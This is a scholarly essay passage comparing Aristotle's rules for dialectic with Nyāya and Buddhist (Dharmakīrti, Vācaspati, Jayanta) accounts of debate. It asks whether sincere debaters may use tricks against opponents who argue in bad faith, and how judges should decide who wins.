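Suppose the question is whether a city should choose its generals by lot, and the answerer says it should. The questioner asks whether a shipowner does better to choose a pilot for skill than by lot. The answerer says yes, and says the same about doctors and builders. The questioner then asks whether skill is the better way to choose people for any work that needs skill. The answerer says no. When the questioner asks for an exception, the answerer admits he can't think of one. He has no argument against the general claim either, but he still refuses to grant it.

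An answerer can follow the form by answering every question yes or no, yet still stop the argument by granting the particular cases and refusing the general claim. Aristotle says that an answerer who has granted the cases must either accept the general claim or offer a counterexample or a counterargument. Otherwise he is ill-tempered and is wrecking the reasoning. Although Aristotle blames temper, a chair could enforce this rule without knowing anyone's mood, by asking for the exception.

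A cleverer obstructor would offer a counterexample. Aristotle allows counterexamples that are only apparent, so the answerer could say that Athens chooses its jurors by lot, then find another poor example once the questioner had dealt with that one. Aristotle also doesn't think a counterargument always justifies refusing to accept a claim. Zeno's argument that nobody can cross a stadium was hard to answer, but people should still say that they can. At some point, somebody has to judge whether the answerer is testing the claim or stalling.

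Aristotle says a questioner must sometimes attack the answerer instead of his position, especially when the answerer lies in wait for him and becomes abusive. Aberdein, in *Was Aristotle a Virtue Argumentation Theorist?*, takes this to mean that Aristotle thought some personal attacks were justified. Aberdein would allow only attacks on faults in how a person argues. The questioner could therefore tell the audience that the answerer is refusing without a reason, but not that he is in debt.

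The questioner can also settle for a weaker argument, for example that a general is more like a pilot than like a juror. Aristotle says the argument may deserve criticism even if the questioner doesn't, because he may have done as well as anyone could with that answerer.

A debater whose opponent cheats could also cheat in return. Aristotle thinks it fair to try anything against someone who will try anything to avoid seeming beaten, but he adds that it is "not good form". He would rather people didn't argue with just anyone, because with some partners any argument is bound to go bad, and even people who are only practising together find it hard not to become contentious. Aberdein notes that this contradicts the Socratic idea that one should never give up on arguing. Aristotle agrees with Plato's *Republic* that the choice of partner matters, but he leaves that choice to each debater, who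 needs to know only whether the other person argues reasonably.

### What the rules miss

If a bad partner can force a good one to argue badly, Aristotle's rules aren't enough, and he more or less admits this when he says that neither side can do the task alone. His explanation of how to assign blame is useful in a practice debate, where the point is to improve, but less useful in a city that has to decide how to choose its generals. Citizens who hear a weak analogy there learn only that the answerer is to blame for it. A judge who could declare the answerer beaten would help more, but Aristotle doesn't give anyone that power in his chapters on the answerer's duties.

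A debater's bad purpose may also not show in anything he says or does in the debate. Aristotle can reply that it usually will, since a debater determined to win will probably need to commit a foul sooner or later. But he also describes a trick that is very hard to detect. He reports that a questioner who wants to lead someone into a paradox should say he is asking only because he wants to know, much as a sealioner does.

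Aristotle's rules would also let Ben keep quiet about the supper at his inn. As Mendonça explains, the questioner in this kind of debate introduces all the propositions, and the answerer only accepts or rejects them. Ben could therefore play the answerer's part perfectly without mentioning the supper.

One could look for a debater's purpose outside the debate. Aristotle's sophist makes money from his reputation, and other people can find out whether he charges fees. But doctors charge fees too, so one would still have to show that the wisdom he sold wasn't real.

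### Whether Aristotle had a virtue theory of argument

Some present-day philosophers hold virtue theories of argument, which judge arguing partly by the character of the people who do it. Aberdein, who is one of them, concludes that, as a matter of history, Aristotle was not. Even if Aristotle had a theory of virtue and a theory of argument, he could have held both without connecting them. Aberdein also doubts that he had either. Aristotle had no word that quite means "argumentation", since *logos* is too broad and *syllogismos* too narrow, so he may not have thought of it as a single subject. Scholars also dispute whether he was a virtue ethicist.

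Aberdein knows of no direct reference to virtue in Aristotle's works on formal logic, and finds only a few relevant passages in the *Topics*. In one, Aristotle warns answerers not to defend claims that a bad person would choose, such as that doing injustice is better than suffering it, because listeners will think they believe such claims and hate them for it. Aberdein observes that this warning is about the answerer's reputation, and concerns the claim more than the way someone argues for it.

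Aberdein still thinks virtue theorists can learn from Aristotle, especially from the *Rhetoric*, which says that audiences trust a speaker who seems to have good sense, virtue and goodwill. A speaker without good sense gets things wrong, one without virtue doesn't say what he thinks, and one without goodwill may know the best advice and not give it. These three qualities are close to the knowledge, frankness and goodwill that Socrates looked for in Callicles. But Socrates wanted a partner who really had them, while Aristotle is explaining how speakers persuade, which only requires seeming to have them. Aberdein suggests that Aristotle would rely on the *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom in his ethics, to see through a speaker who is pretending. This doesn't help an audience that has no such person or can't tell who it is.

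Finley (2023), in *From Virtue Argumentation to Virtue Dialogue Theory*, argues against Aberdein that the essential features of dialectic and rhetoric, as Aristotle understood them, are in tension with virtue theories of argument. The *Rhetoric*'s passage on sophists supports her, at least on dialectic, because Aristotle calls people dialecticians for their skill, whatever their purpose. In the *Topics* he does call someone who asks contentious questions a bad dialectician, but he is judging the questions, which anyone present can hear.

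## Nyāya: discussion reserved for dispassionate partners

Aristotle let debaters choose their partners, but the *Nyāyasūtra* advises them whom to choose for discussion, the kind of debate that aims at the truth. This advice comes near the end of the fourth book, but the definition of discussion, in the first book, does not mention partners or motives.

The definition of discussion in sūtra 1.2.1 requires opposing positions, sources of knowledge, suppositional reasoning, five-part proofs, and no contradiction of settled tenets. Sūtra 4.2.47 (4.2.48 in some editions) lists the partners: a pupil, a teacher, a fellow student, learned authorities, and people who seek the highest good, which for Nyāya is release from the cycle of rebirth. All of them must be free from envy.

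The two passages probably have different origins. Preisendanz (2000) argues in *Debate and Independent Reasoning vs. Tradition* that the compilers took the second from another text, close to the tradition behind Caraka's chapter on debate. The second passage uses a different word for friendly debate, *saṃvāda* (colloquy), and the sūtra after the list allows a colloquy in which one partner holds no opposing position. Under sūtra 1.2.1, that would not count as a discussion. The commentators treated the *Nyāyasūtra* as a single work, so they had to explain how this form of argument belonged with this kind of person.

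### The form of a discussion

Vātsyāyana explains the five parts in the *Nyaya-Bhasya*, his commentary on the *Nyāyasūtra*. Suppose a debater wants to prove that sound is not eternal. He states this thesis and gives the reason that sound is a product. He cites a familiar example, such as dishes, which are products and not eternal. Then he applies the example to sound, which is also a product, and concludes that sound is not eternal. His partner can see exactly which step to attack. Vātsyāyana matches the first four parts with the four sources of knowledge that Nyāya accepts: the thesis with testimony, the reason with inference, the example with perception and the application with analogy. The match looks a little forced, but it shows that he expected a complete proof to give people knowledge as well as agreement.

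Suppositional reasoning (*tarka*) helps when a question is still open. The debater supposes one answer and looks for unacceptable consequences. Vātsyāyana asks whether the self, the part of a person that knows things, had a beginning. If it did, it came into existence together with its body, so its body and sensations can't be the results of what it did in earlier lives. Nor could it ever have moved from one body to another. It is better, then, to suppose that the self had no beginning. Vātsyāyana adds that this reasoning only permits people to accept the answer, and that a source of knowledge still has to establish it. (The argument would have no force with someone who doubted rebirth.)

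The partners aim at certainty, which the compilers define as settling a matter after considering the arguments on both sides. Vātsyāyana discusses the objection that both debaters are usually certain before they start. Jayanta accepts that they may be, but says, in Keating's translation, that each may begin to doubt partway through because the other's arguments are strong. They then have to continue until they have removed the doubt. Jayanta also thinks nobody would start reasoning without some prospect of finishing.

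### How dispassion entered the definition

Someone who wants to win can state a five-part proof as well as anyone, so the commentators separated discussion from disputation by motive as well as by method. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, quotes Vātsyāyana, who explains hostile debate as driven by a desire to win and not to know the truth. Jayanta included dispassion in his definition of discussion, and Sasaki notes that the Nyāya school basically equated discussion with talk between dispassionate people. The motive of such people explains why they would keep to the form even when a trick might help them.

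Dispassion seems to demand more than the list of partners does, because someone can be free from envy and still want to win. Keating says the Sanskrit word is strongly associated with release from rebirth, though one could also translate it as "sober-minded" or "impartial". If it meant having no desires at all, hardly anyone could hold a discussion, least of all a pupil who studies because he wants release. Jayanta recommends discussion with dispassionate pupils and fellow students, so he must have thought some ordinary students qualified.

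Nyāya requires discussion partners to be free of envy, which the sixth-century commentator Uddyotakara defines as the desire to keep others from something that is common to all and that nobody has yet acquired. Keating suggests that in a discussion this common thing is the truth. An envious debater may obstruct his partner because he sees that the partner is close to the right answer. This may also be why the *Seventh Letter* calls for people to refute each other without envy.

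Nyāya authors disagreed about whether a dispassionate person could criticise a view without defending one of his own. Keating mentions an early philosopher, Sānātani, who accepted a truth-seeking discussion of roughly this kind. In the fourteenth century, Veṅkaṭanātha rejected the idea, arguing that a truly dispassionate person would not be satisfied with criticism and would want to reach a conviction about how things are. This seems too strict, because a person can honestly see that a proof fails without knowing the right answer. Ben's question about the healthy people who drank from the well was useful before anyone had another explanation of the illness.

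### Caraka's friendly and hostile colloquies

Physicians already had a scheme for matching the style of a debate to the people in it. Preisendanz (2009), in *Logic, Debate and Epistemology in Ancient Indian Medical Science*, explains that Caraka's account of colloquies comes in a chapter on medical training, after advice on choosing a teacher. Caraka's terms for friendly and hostile colloquies are related to the terms for peace and war in writings on statecraft. In hostile colloquies, physicians dealt with quacks and with rival schools competing with them for work.

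Before a hostile colloquy, Caraka says, a physician should assess whether his opponent is better than he is, worse, or about equal. Caraka reports that some people recommend rough tactics even against a better opponent, but says that the wise do not. The physician should also assess whether the audience is learned or ignorant, and whether it is friendly, neutral or prejudiced. He should never dispute before a prejudiced audience, however learned. That last rule is good advice for anyone who wants the better argument to win, but the rest of the assessment mostly tells him how much bad argument will go unnoticed, since a learned audience would recognize nonsense. Caraka even explains how to win the audience over beforehand.

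For Caraka, a physician adopts friendliness for the occasion. He can be gentle with a colleague and ridicule a rival on the same day, and Caraka lists fame among the benefits of colloquies. The Nyāya commentators wanted a more lasting disposition. Sasaki points out that Vātsyāyana doesn't accept profit, honour or reputation as a purpose even of hostile debate.

Caraka also noticed that people can learn from someone who wants to win, and gives this as a reason for praising colloquies. A teacher who is pleased with his pupil passes on his secret knowledge gradually and in order, but in the excitement of a dispute he will blurt it all out at once to defeat his opponent. Nyāya discussion would lose this advantage unless dispassionate partners shared what they knew without provocation, as they presumably should.

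### How Jayanta changes the rules

Nyāya has twenty-two points of defeat. In a disputation, a debater has to watch for them constantly, because failing to notice an opponent's fault is itself a point of defeat. Jayanta thinks that only some of them apply in discussion, and that partners should use those differently.

Those that still apply concern the argument itself. If a debater leaves out one of the five parts, or gives a reason that doesn't support his thesis, his partner should point it out. The partner should also point out superfluous reasons and examples. Vācaspati Miśra, another Nyāya commentator, explains that even good ones are a fault because they clutter the hearer's mind and so keep him from understanding the truth.

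Faults of performance don't count in a discussion. Suppose a pupil is arguing that sound is not eternal, and when his partner asks for an example he can't think of one. In a disputation this is a point of defeat, called having no idea (*apratibhā*). Jayanta says that in a discussion a momentary blank gives the partner no right to claim victory. The blank reflects the pupil's memory or nerves and has no bearing on whether sound is eternal. If he thinks of an example a minute later, such as a dish, his argument is just as good. Failing to restate what the other side has said before answering it is another point of defeat that wouldn't end a discussion. *Indian Logic Part 03*, a modern survey, describes much of the Nyāya list of points of defeat as dealing with the humdrum problems of oral debate.

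The partners need to correct even accidental mistakes in the argument because otherwise, Jayanta says, they would not have completely justified their conclusion. But the discussion can continue after a correction. If the pupil compares sound to the self, which Nyāya philosophers consider eternal and uncreated, his partner can explain why the comparison is wrong and let him try another. As Keating reads Jayanta, a debater loses only when he abandons his thesis, since he then has nothing left to defend.

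Jayanta also had to interpret the phrase about not contradicting settled tenets. Uddyotakara thought it brought in a point of defeat for contradicting an established doctrine, even on a side issue. On this reading, the pupil would lose a debate about sound if he remarked in passing that selves begin at birth, which his school denies. Vātsyāyana took the phrase to exclude only a reason that contradicts the debater's own thesis, and Jayanta agreed. The remark about selves may need correcting, but it doesn't affect the pupil's case.

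Discussion allows no quibbles (*chala*), which are misreadings of the other side's words. In the usual example, someone says that a boy has a new (*nava*) blanket, and the opponent objects that he has only one, because *nava* also means "nine" in Sanskrit. The objection is true but irrelevant to whether the blanket is new. Jayanta also excludes misleading objections (*jāti*), which depend on an irrelevant likeness or difference. He says that discussion is free of self-centredness because nobody in it uses fallacies on purpose.

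The case against misleading objections is weaker, because some of those on the Nyāya list are quite good. Prets discusses one raised against the argument that sound, like a pot, is not eternal because effort produces it. The objector says that effort sometimes only reveals what was already there, so sound might be eternal and merely become audible when someone speaks. Vātsyāyana replies that if sound existed all along, something must have kept people from hearing it. Prets thinks that debaters who got into trouble here should have blamed themselves for not giving this reply. Prets had earlier questioned, in *Futile and false rejoinders* (2001), whether such objections were merely tricks. A dispassionate partner ought to be able to raise the objection about sound, since he may not know whether it is irrelevant until somebody answers it.

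Most of Jayanta's changes would be risky with someone who wanted to win. He could excuse every evasion as a momentary lapse of memory, or admit each mistake and replace it with another, much like Aristotle's obstructive answerer, who keeps offering poor counterexamples. Strict penalties discourage this. Among dispassionate partners they would mainly do harm, because a lapse of memory could end the debate before anyone had found out whether the thesis was true. Jayanta can make the rules lenient because he has already assumed good partners.

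### A discussion between rivals

Jayanta also wrote a play, *Much Ado About Religion*, in which two people who are not dispassionate agree to a discussion. The play is set in Kashmir under King Śaṅkaravarman, whom Jayanta advised. The main character, Saṅkarṣaṇa, is a young follower of Mīmāṃsā, a school that interprets and defends the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. He announces that he means to humiliate the Vedas' enemies. In the first act, which Keating analyses, he eavesdrops at a Buddhist monastery, disapproves of the monks' meat and alcohol, and trades insults with a monk named Dharmottara.

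Some onlookers agree to be the arbiters, but they set conditions. The debaters must speak correctly and moderately, and must avoid quibbles, misleading objections and points of defeat. They must not use harsh words or frown, and they must have "no envy at all" in their hearts. The arbiters say they are ready to judge if this is to be a discussion among virtuous people, and both men accept.

Saṅkarṣaṇa and the monk Dharmottara argue about the Buddhist doctrine that everything lasts only for a moment. Saṅkarṣaṇa restates the doctrine, and Dharmottara grudgingly admits that the restatement is accurate. Dharmottara's reason for the doctrine is that things exist. Saṅkarṣaṇa objects that no example could support this, because the doctrine covers everything, so any example would itself be in dispute. Dharmottara replies that one can show the connection between existing and being momentary by showing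 that nothing permanent could exist. A permanent thing could not produce effects one after another without changing, and could not produce them simultaneously either, so whatever exists must be momentary.

Saṅkarṣaṇa and Dharmottara despise each other, but here they give proper reasons and answer them, until Saṅkarṣaṇa sneers and calls Dharmottara a fool. Saṅkarṣaṇa's young friend and the monk's pupil nearly come to blows. After everyone calms down, Saṅkarṣaṇa talks for so long that the arbiters tell him to stop. Dharmottara sits in silence with his eyes lowered, drawing on the ground. The arbiters treat his silence as agreement and say that he has himself confirmed Saṅkarṣaṇa's position.

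The arbiters could see frowns and hear insults, though Saṅkarṣaṇa wins despite his own. But they could do nothing about envy except ask the debaters to promise not to feel it. Saṅkarṣaṇa sneers, which leads Keating to suspect that he broke this promise too. Keating considers him more of a wrangler than a partner in discussion, partly because he attacks the Buddhist doctrine without arguing at length for an alternative.

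The verdict is also doubtful. Dharmottara's silence lasts too long to be a momentary lapse, but Saṅkarṣaṇa had overwhelmed him with arguments, and he may have given up, like Callicles, because he wanted the conversation to end. The arbiters already believed in the Vedas, and Keating thinks Saṅkarṣaṇa appeals to that belief by hinting that the Buddhist path is crooked. Jayanta named the character after a historical Buddhist philosopher whose writing had answered the objection about examples, so a well-prepared monk would have had more to say.

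### Whether discussion is really teaching

Hugh Nicholson, in *The shift from agonistic to non-agonistic debate in early Nyāya* (2010), doubts that Nyāya authors meant a contest like this by discussion. Keating reports his argument. The *Nyāyasūtra* contains remnants of an older manual for winning debates. The commentators wanted debate to lead to knowledge and release from rebirth, and found it increasingly hard to explain how the old techniques related to those goals. Their model of a discussion was a lesson in which a teacher and a pupil act out a debate. They kept a few points of defeat because, according to Nicholson, a debate without the possibility of defeat would no longer be a debate.

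Much of the evidence fits. The list of partners starts with the pupil and the teacher, and a colloquy without an opposing position would suit a pupil who has a question but no view of his own. Prets quotes Vātsyāyana as saying that colloquies are for removing doubts, understanding what one did not know, and confirming what one had already concluded, and a good lesson does all three. Desnitskaya (2020) also finds Indian models of dialogue without a contest in ritual disputes, the late Vedic Upaniṣads, and works on grammar.

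Keating replies that Nicholson confuses whether people who seek the truth may use fallacies with whether they may be rivals. Someone can forbid fallacies and still allow rivalry. In Keating's view, Jayanta thought of this possibility, because the arbiters in his play call the contest a discussion even though the debaters belong to hostile traditions and have an audience.

Keating is right to separate the questions, and Jayanta's remark about people who begin to doubt halfway through supports him. A teacher acting out a debate already knows how it will end, so his pupil's arguments would hardly make him doubt. The play supports Keating less well. Jayanta defines discussion as dispassionate, and Saṅkarṣaṇa wants to humiliate someone, so by that definition the arbiters are wrong about what they are watching. Keating concludes that the play shows how hard it is to keep a discussion from turning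 into wrangling.

He could still say that two people are dispassionate if they enjoy competing but care more about the truth. That is probably the only kind of dispassion most people could manage. But none of Jayanta's characters in this act manages it, and when he gives advice in his own voice, he recommends pupils and fellow students as partners.

### Inquiry within one tradition

A teacher, his pupil and the pupil's fellow students normally belong to the same tradition. In her paper on debate and tradition, Preisendanz concludes that the colloquy was for people who identified with orthodox Brahmin tradition. Her conclusion depends partly on one word in the list of partners, where modern editions often have "distinguished" people and she argues for "learned authorities". Her reading makes it more likely that these partners were respected figures within the tradition, since distinguished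 people could come from anywhere.

Talking to people who share one's assumptions has advantages. Vātsyāyana's argument that the self had no beginning can start only if both partners believe in rebirth, and they could discuss little else about the self if they had to defend rebirth every time. Physicians discussing a difficult case, similarly, would not want to begin by proving that medicine works. A pupil is also more likely to admit confusion when no rival is there to use it against him.

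But Nyāya authors also had a motive for keeping sincere debate within the tradition. Many orthodox writers distrusted people who reasoned for themselves. Preisendanz retells a story from the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, in which the god Indra appears as a jackal and says he was reborn as an animal because he had been a scholar who loved reasoning and criticised the Veda. Vātsyāyana reassured orthodox critics that any inference contradicting perception or tradition only looks like reasoning. According to Keating, Jayanta thought Nyāya's main task was to defend the authority of the Vedas against doubt. If an argument can be rejected in advance for contradicting tradition, the partners may be examining only the questions that tradition leaves open.

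The restriction did the most harm on the subject Nyāya authors cared about most. They believed in a lasting self, and Buddhists denied that there was one. A fellow student could argue the Buddhist side for practice, as Aristotle's answerer could speak for Heraclitus, but he would have to know the Buddhist arguments well and want to make them as strong as possible. Actual Buddhists could expect disputation or wrangling, which the *Nyāyasūtra* compares to a hedge of thorns around seedlings. They were therefore the most likely to meet with tricks, even though they were the people most likely to find a mistake in the doctrine.

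The definition of discussion doesn't require this. Vātsyāyana and Jayanta read the clause about settled tenets as only stopping a debater from contradicting his own thesis, and a Buddhist could comply with that as easily as anyone. A Buddhist monk who wanted release from rebirth and envied nobody might claim a place on the list, among the people who seek the highest good, though Preisendanz's reading makes it unlikely that the compilers had him in mind. A teacher who couldn't judge whether a stranger was envious may have settled for asking which school he belonged to, which is much easier to find out.

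## Dharmakīrti and Vācaspati on whether a sincere debater may use tricks

The Nyāya hedge of thorns was partly meant to keep Buddhists out, and the Buddhist Dharmakīrti wrote the sharpest attack on it. Scholars usually date him to about 600–660, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments that he was active as early as the mid-sixth century. In the *Vādanyāya*, his work on winning and losing debates, he argues that people who care about the truth should never use tricks, even against people who don't care about it. Vācaspati Miśra later replied for Nyāya that a sincere debater may cheat in some emergencies.

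### Thorns around seedlings

The *Nyāyasūtra* says that disputation and wrangling, the two kinds of debate other than discussion, protect a person's grasp of the truth as thorny branches protect sprouting seeds. Prets takes this to mean that hostile debate is for defending what the school already holds to be true, not for gaining knowledge.

Vātsyāyana adds, in a comment that Sasaki quotes in Sanskrit, that the protection is for people who don't yet know the truth, still have their faults, and are working to improve. Suppose a pupil has concluded, correctly in his school's view, that the self outlasts the body. He doesn't understand the reasons very well, so a clever visitor could talk him out of it. If he can send the visitor away confused, he keeps the belief long enough to learn why it is true.

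Vātsyāyana admits that people enter these debates because they want to win, but he still requires them to have a respectable purpose, the protection of knowledge. The two motives are compatible, as when a lawyer badly wants to win a case because she believes her client is innocent. But wanting to win doesn't help her judge when to stop, and neither does her belief in her client if she is wrong about him.

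The thorns also appear in the *Upāyahṛdaya*, an early Buddhist manual, where they protect mango trees. Sasaki thinks that the compilers of the *Nyāyasūtra* either took the comparison from there or shared a source with its author. The Buddhist author uses it to explain why he is writing about debate. He says that without such a book clever talkers would deceive confused people, and he denies that he wants victory, profit or reputation. His defence is to teach readers to tell good arguments from bad ones, which makes tricks less effective whoever uses them, while the Nyāya defence works only if the debater using it is better at tricks than his opponent.

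### Tricks, slaps and fire

Dharmakīrti's complaint is partly about character. He says that good people write treatises to benefit others, so they don't teach their readers to talk nonsense, boast or humiliate an opponent. Members of a learned assembly also shouldn't help people who do these things for profit or praise. He concludes that a debate between people seeking victory has no legitimate place. Sudo (2021) notes that Buddhists generally accepted only *vāda*, though some, such as the fourth-century philosopher Asaṅga, counted disputation as part of *vāda*.

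A Nyāya author could answer that good people sometimes have to do unpleasant things. Dharmakīrti considers a version of this reply, that good people should use tricks when they need them to protect the truth. He replies that, by the same reasoning, they should also protect it with fingernails, slaps and weapons, or by setting the opponent on fire.

The comparison works against anyone who thinks that protecting the truth is enough by itself to excuse a trick. Someone who would allow quibbles but not arson has to find a relevant difference between them. The obvious one is that a quibble injures nobody, at least physically. But a quibble is worse in one respect, because a spectator who falls for it thinks he has heard a reason, whereas a man who gives in to a beating knows he hasn't been given one.

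Dharmakīrti also argues that tricks don't protect the truth. Tormenting an opponent with nonsense doesn't establish anything, and a sound argument will convince learned people without it. He concludes that a debater protects the truth by setting out the proof and refuting whatever only looks like a proof. This seems right about learned people, but it leaves open what to do when the audience isn't learned, which is the case that worried Vācaspati.

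### A contest with a different way to win

Dharmakīrti recognised an expansive kind of discussion with no rules of victory or defeat. Gokhale, in *Vadanyaya of Dharmakirti*, compares it to Nyāya discussion, except that any two people interested in a subject could hold one. But the debate Dharmakīrti recommends, the "debate of good people" (*satāṃ vādaḥ*), has a winner and a loser and takes place before witnesses. The speaker should put his argument so that an opponent who wants the truth will understand it, and so that the people nearby won't be misled even if the opponent doesn't. Śāntarakṣita, who wrote a commentary on the *Vādanyāya*, explains that an opponent may be too attached to his own side to accept a good argument. So Dharmakīrti doesn't need both debaters to be dispassionate, which is an advantage over the Nyāya list of partners.

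The proponent in a debate must prove his thesis, and the opponent must find the faults in the proof. Dharmakīrti therefore gives each of them one condition of defeat, and uses an ambiguity in Sanskrit compounds to make each condition cover two failures. A proponent can fail to state what would prove his thesis, or can state something that doesn't prove it. An opponent can fail to point out a fault, or can point out something that isn't one.

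According to Sasaki (2014), in *Acceptance and interpretation of Dharmakīrti's theory of nigrahasthāna in the Nyāyamañjarī*, Dharmakīrti kept only five of the twenty-two Nyāya points of defeat. These are leaving out something the proof needs, adding something it doesn't need, having no idea what to reply, giving a fallacious reason, and changing the subject. In the standard example of changing the subject, a debater argues that sound is eternal because nobody can touch it, then explains the grammar of the word "reason". Dharmakīrti thought that most of the remaining seventeen overlapped with other items on the list. Jayanta replied that the *Nyāyasūtra* already divides all the points of defeat into not understanding and misunderstanding, that the twenty-two were only meant as clear examples, and that Dharmakīrti had therefore added nothing.

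Jayanta may be right about the list, but Dharmakīrti also changed what follows from a fault. Committing one isn't enough to lose. A proponent wins only by making the truth known, and an opponent wins only by removing a mistake, which he does by showing a real fault in the proof. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's interpretation of nigrahasthāna (2)*, works out what happens in each case:

| The proof | What the opponent does | What happens next | Result |
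|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Finds no fault | – | The proponent wins |
| Sound | Alleges a false fault | The proponent rebuts it | The proponent wins |
| Sound | Alleges a false fault | The proponent can't rebut it | Nobody wins |
| Faulty | Shows the real fault | – | The opponent wins |
| Faulty | Finds no fault | – | Nobody wins |
| Faulty | Alleges a false fault | – | Nobody wins |

In the third row, a proponent argues that sound is not eternal because it is a product, like a pot. We assume this proof is correct. The opponent objects that pots have a colour, so if sound is like a pot, it should have a colour too. This is a bad objection because the proof only needs pots and sounds to be alike in being products, but the proponent is too flustered to point this out.

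In a Nyāya disputation, a proponent with a sound proof can lose if he can't answer an objection, because having no reply is a point of defeat. The opponent may win this way with an objection that he knows is worthless. Under Dharmakīrti's rules, that opponent can't win, since he hasn't removed anybody's mistake and has probably caused one. The proponent doesn't win either, because some of the listeners now think his proof failed, so he hasn't made the truth known to them. This is hard on him, but the debate is meant to benefit the people present, and a sound argument doesn't benefit them if they have wrongly given up on it.

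### What the new rule needs

Under Dharmakīrti's rules, a proponent cannot win with a faulty proof, so if he wants to win he has reason to look for a sound one. An opponent has to find a real fault. In this respect the rules make the desire to win useful, since a debater can satisfy it only by showing people something true.

It does less to curb the desire not to lose. An opponent who faces a sound proof and keeps quiet will lose. If he raises a false objection instead, the proponent may not be able to answer it, and then nobody wins. So although a trick can no longer win him the debate, it might still save him from losing, and for many people that would be reason enough to try it.

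The rules are also hard to apply. The first and fifth rows of the table look the same to someone who can't judge the proof, because in both the proponent has offered a proof and the opponent has found nothing wrong with it. But the proponent wins if the proof is sound, and nobody wins if it is faulty. The third and fourth rows look alike too, because in both an objection goes unanswered. Socrates worried about umpires who understood less than the debaters. Dharmakīrti's judge often has to understand more than they do, because the judge must know which objections are real and which proofs are faulty even when neither debater has shown it.

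So a rule can require a debater to show the truth in order to win, and Dharmakīrti more or less wrote one. But only a judge who can already recognise the truth can be relied on to apply such a rule. A debate before such a judge is still worth holding, because it can teach everyone else. If the judge is weaker, the winner in practice is whoever seems to have shown the truth, so tricks again help a debater win.

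Tibetan Buddhists who took over Dharmakīrti's theory argued about the arbiter's mistakes. Jamtsho (2026), in *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate*, compares two of them. mTshur ston, who lived around 1200, listed sixteen occasions for defeat or punishment. Three applied to the arbiter: giving no judgement when the debaters disagree, giving a wrong one, or giving one that doesn't fit the context. mTshur ston admitted that he hadn't found these three in the treatises. His pupil Sakya Paṇḍita rejected them and said that only the debaters could lose. Following Dharmakīrti, he also held that beating someone by falsehood and trickery doesn't count as a victory. mTshur ston had noticed a gap, since a wrong verdict can do more damage than a bad argument. But whoever decided that the arbiter was wrong could also be mistaken.

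Even a competent judge needs a theory of what a proof is, and Nyāya and Dharmakīrti had different ones. In Nyāya, a debater who leaves out his thesis commits a fault, because his proof lacks one of its five parts. Dharmakīrti faults a debater for stating his thesis, because listeners can work it out from the rest and it adds nothing to the proof. Two debaters could therefore each argue perfectly by their own school's standards and deserve to lose by the other's. Dharmakīrti's rule seems needlessly strict, since his aim is to help people understand and stating a thesis rarely misleads anyone.

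Ben would win under Dharmakīrti's rules, and would deserve to, because he removed a mistake by showing that Ada's figures didn't count against the well. He could still say nothing about the supper, which is a further limit that no judge could remove.

### Vācaspati's emergency

In a passage given by Sasaki, Vācaspati describes a situation in which he thinks hostile debate is justified. A man attacks the Vedas, the Brahmins and the belief in a life after death. He is either conceited about a doctrine he has only half understood, or has no taste for real learning and wants money and fame. He presents bad arguments to powerful people on whom the public depends. If a debater wants to answer him but can't think of a proper refutation, Vācaspati allows the debater to use disputation and wrangling to protect knowledge.

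Suppose a speaker at a royal court argues that nobody has ever seen the next world, so the king is wasting his money on sacrifices. The king begins to nod in agreement. A Brahmin in the audience is sure there is a good answer but can't think of it. He notices that one of the speaker's words has a second meaning, pretends to have understood it that way, and gets a laugh. The king loses interest in the speaker and goes on paying for the sacrifices.

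Vācaspati calls the debater's failure to find an answer *apratibhā*, which is also the name of the point of defeat for that failure. By the rules of disputation, the Brahmin is therefore already losing when he starts to cheat. In a discussion of the kind Jayanta describes, a friendly partner would wait for him to find an answer. His opponent at court won't, and the king may decide before he finds one, so the Brahmin uses a trick to gain time.

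This is a much better argument for tricks than the comparison with seedlings, because it is narrow. The debater has looked for an honest reply first. The listeners can do serious harm if they are misled, and they can't judge the arguments, so Dharmakīrti's point that sound reasoning convinces the learned doesn't apply to them.

Vācaspati also answers the charge that good people don't teach tricks. He says the sage who composed the *Nyāyasūtra* was supremely compassionate and taught ways of deceiving people only to protect knowledge, not for worldly gain. But the conceited speaker could study the same book, and he would probably find the chapters on quibbles more useful than the Brahmin did.

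Sasaki leaves open whether Vācaspati's debater is supposed to want to win, because the editions differ. In some, Vācaspati drops Vātsyāyana's explanation of hostile debate as debate from a desire to win, and the omission might be a concession to Dharmakīrti. Another edition includes the desire to win in the same sentence.

### A contestant who doesn't want to win

Bhāsarvajña, another Nyāya author, is clearer about the motive. He agrees that people who want release from rebirth should stay away from contests for profit and fame, and says they learn about these contests to avoid them. But if a victory-seeker provokes a dispassionate person who can't get out of the debate because of pressure from others, Bhāsarvajña says the dispassionate person should take part, to benefit others and to protect the sprout of knowledge in himself and his pupils. Without the thorns, he says, Buddhists and other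 such animals would eat the sprout.

Dharmakīrti held that good people debate for the purpose of "benefiting others", and Sasaki thinks that Bhāsarvajña borrowed this purpose without acknowledgment. If so, Bhāsarvajña used his opponent's motive to defend the methods his opponent had condemned. His position also complicates the Nyāya scheme, because his debater uses the methods of disputation with the motive of discussion, and listeners could not tell him apart from an ordinary cheat.

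Bhāsarvajña hopes to benefit even the opponent, by giving him faith in the teaching about release and in the people who teach it. For Dharmakīrti, listeners benefit by understanding an argument or seeing through a bad one. Someone impressed by a quibble understands nothing new, though he may now trust the man who made it. That trust helps him if the man's teaching is true. But the same quibble would have produced the same trust in a false teaching, so it doesn't make him any more likely to end up believing the truth.

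### Whether good motives excuse bad moves

In a 2022 article on this dispute, Keating concludes that Vācaspati's position is in unresolvable tension with other Nyāya commitments.

The plainest difficulty is that a quibble can't give the king knowledge. As Keating explains in his earlier paper, Nyāya philosophers thought that a person who understands a well-formed inference with a genuine reason comes to know its conclusion, and a quibble contains no genuine reason. Vācaspati could answer that a quibble is only meant to protect, as a hedge protects seeds without making them grow, and that preventing a false belief is worth something even if no knowledge replaces it. This answer would be enough if he claimed only that tricks protect, but he also says that the debater states the truth by means of disputation and wrangling, which is harder to defend when the means include deliberately misunderstanding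 what someone has said.

A deeper difficulty is that Vācaspati lets the debater cheat just when he has most reason to wonder whether he is wrong. Jayanta's debaters could begin to doubt when the other side argued well, and Vācaspati's debater has just heard an argument he can't answer. Vācaspati tells his readers that the argument is bad, but the debater can't say what is bad about it, and a sound argument might look much the same to him.

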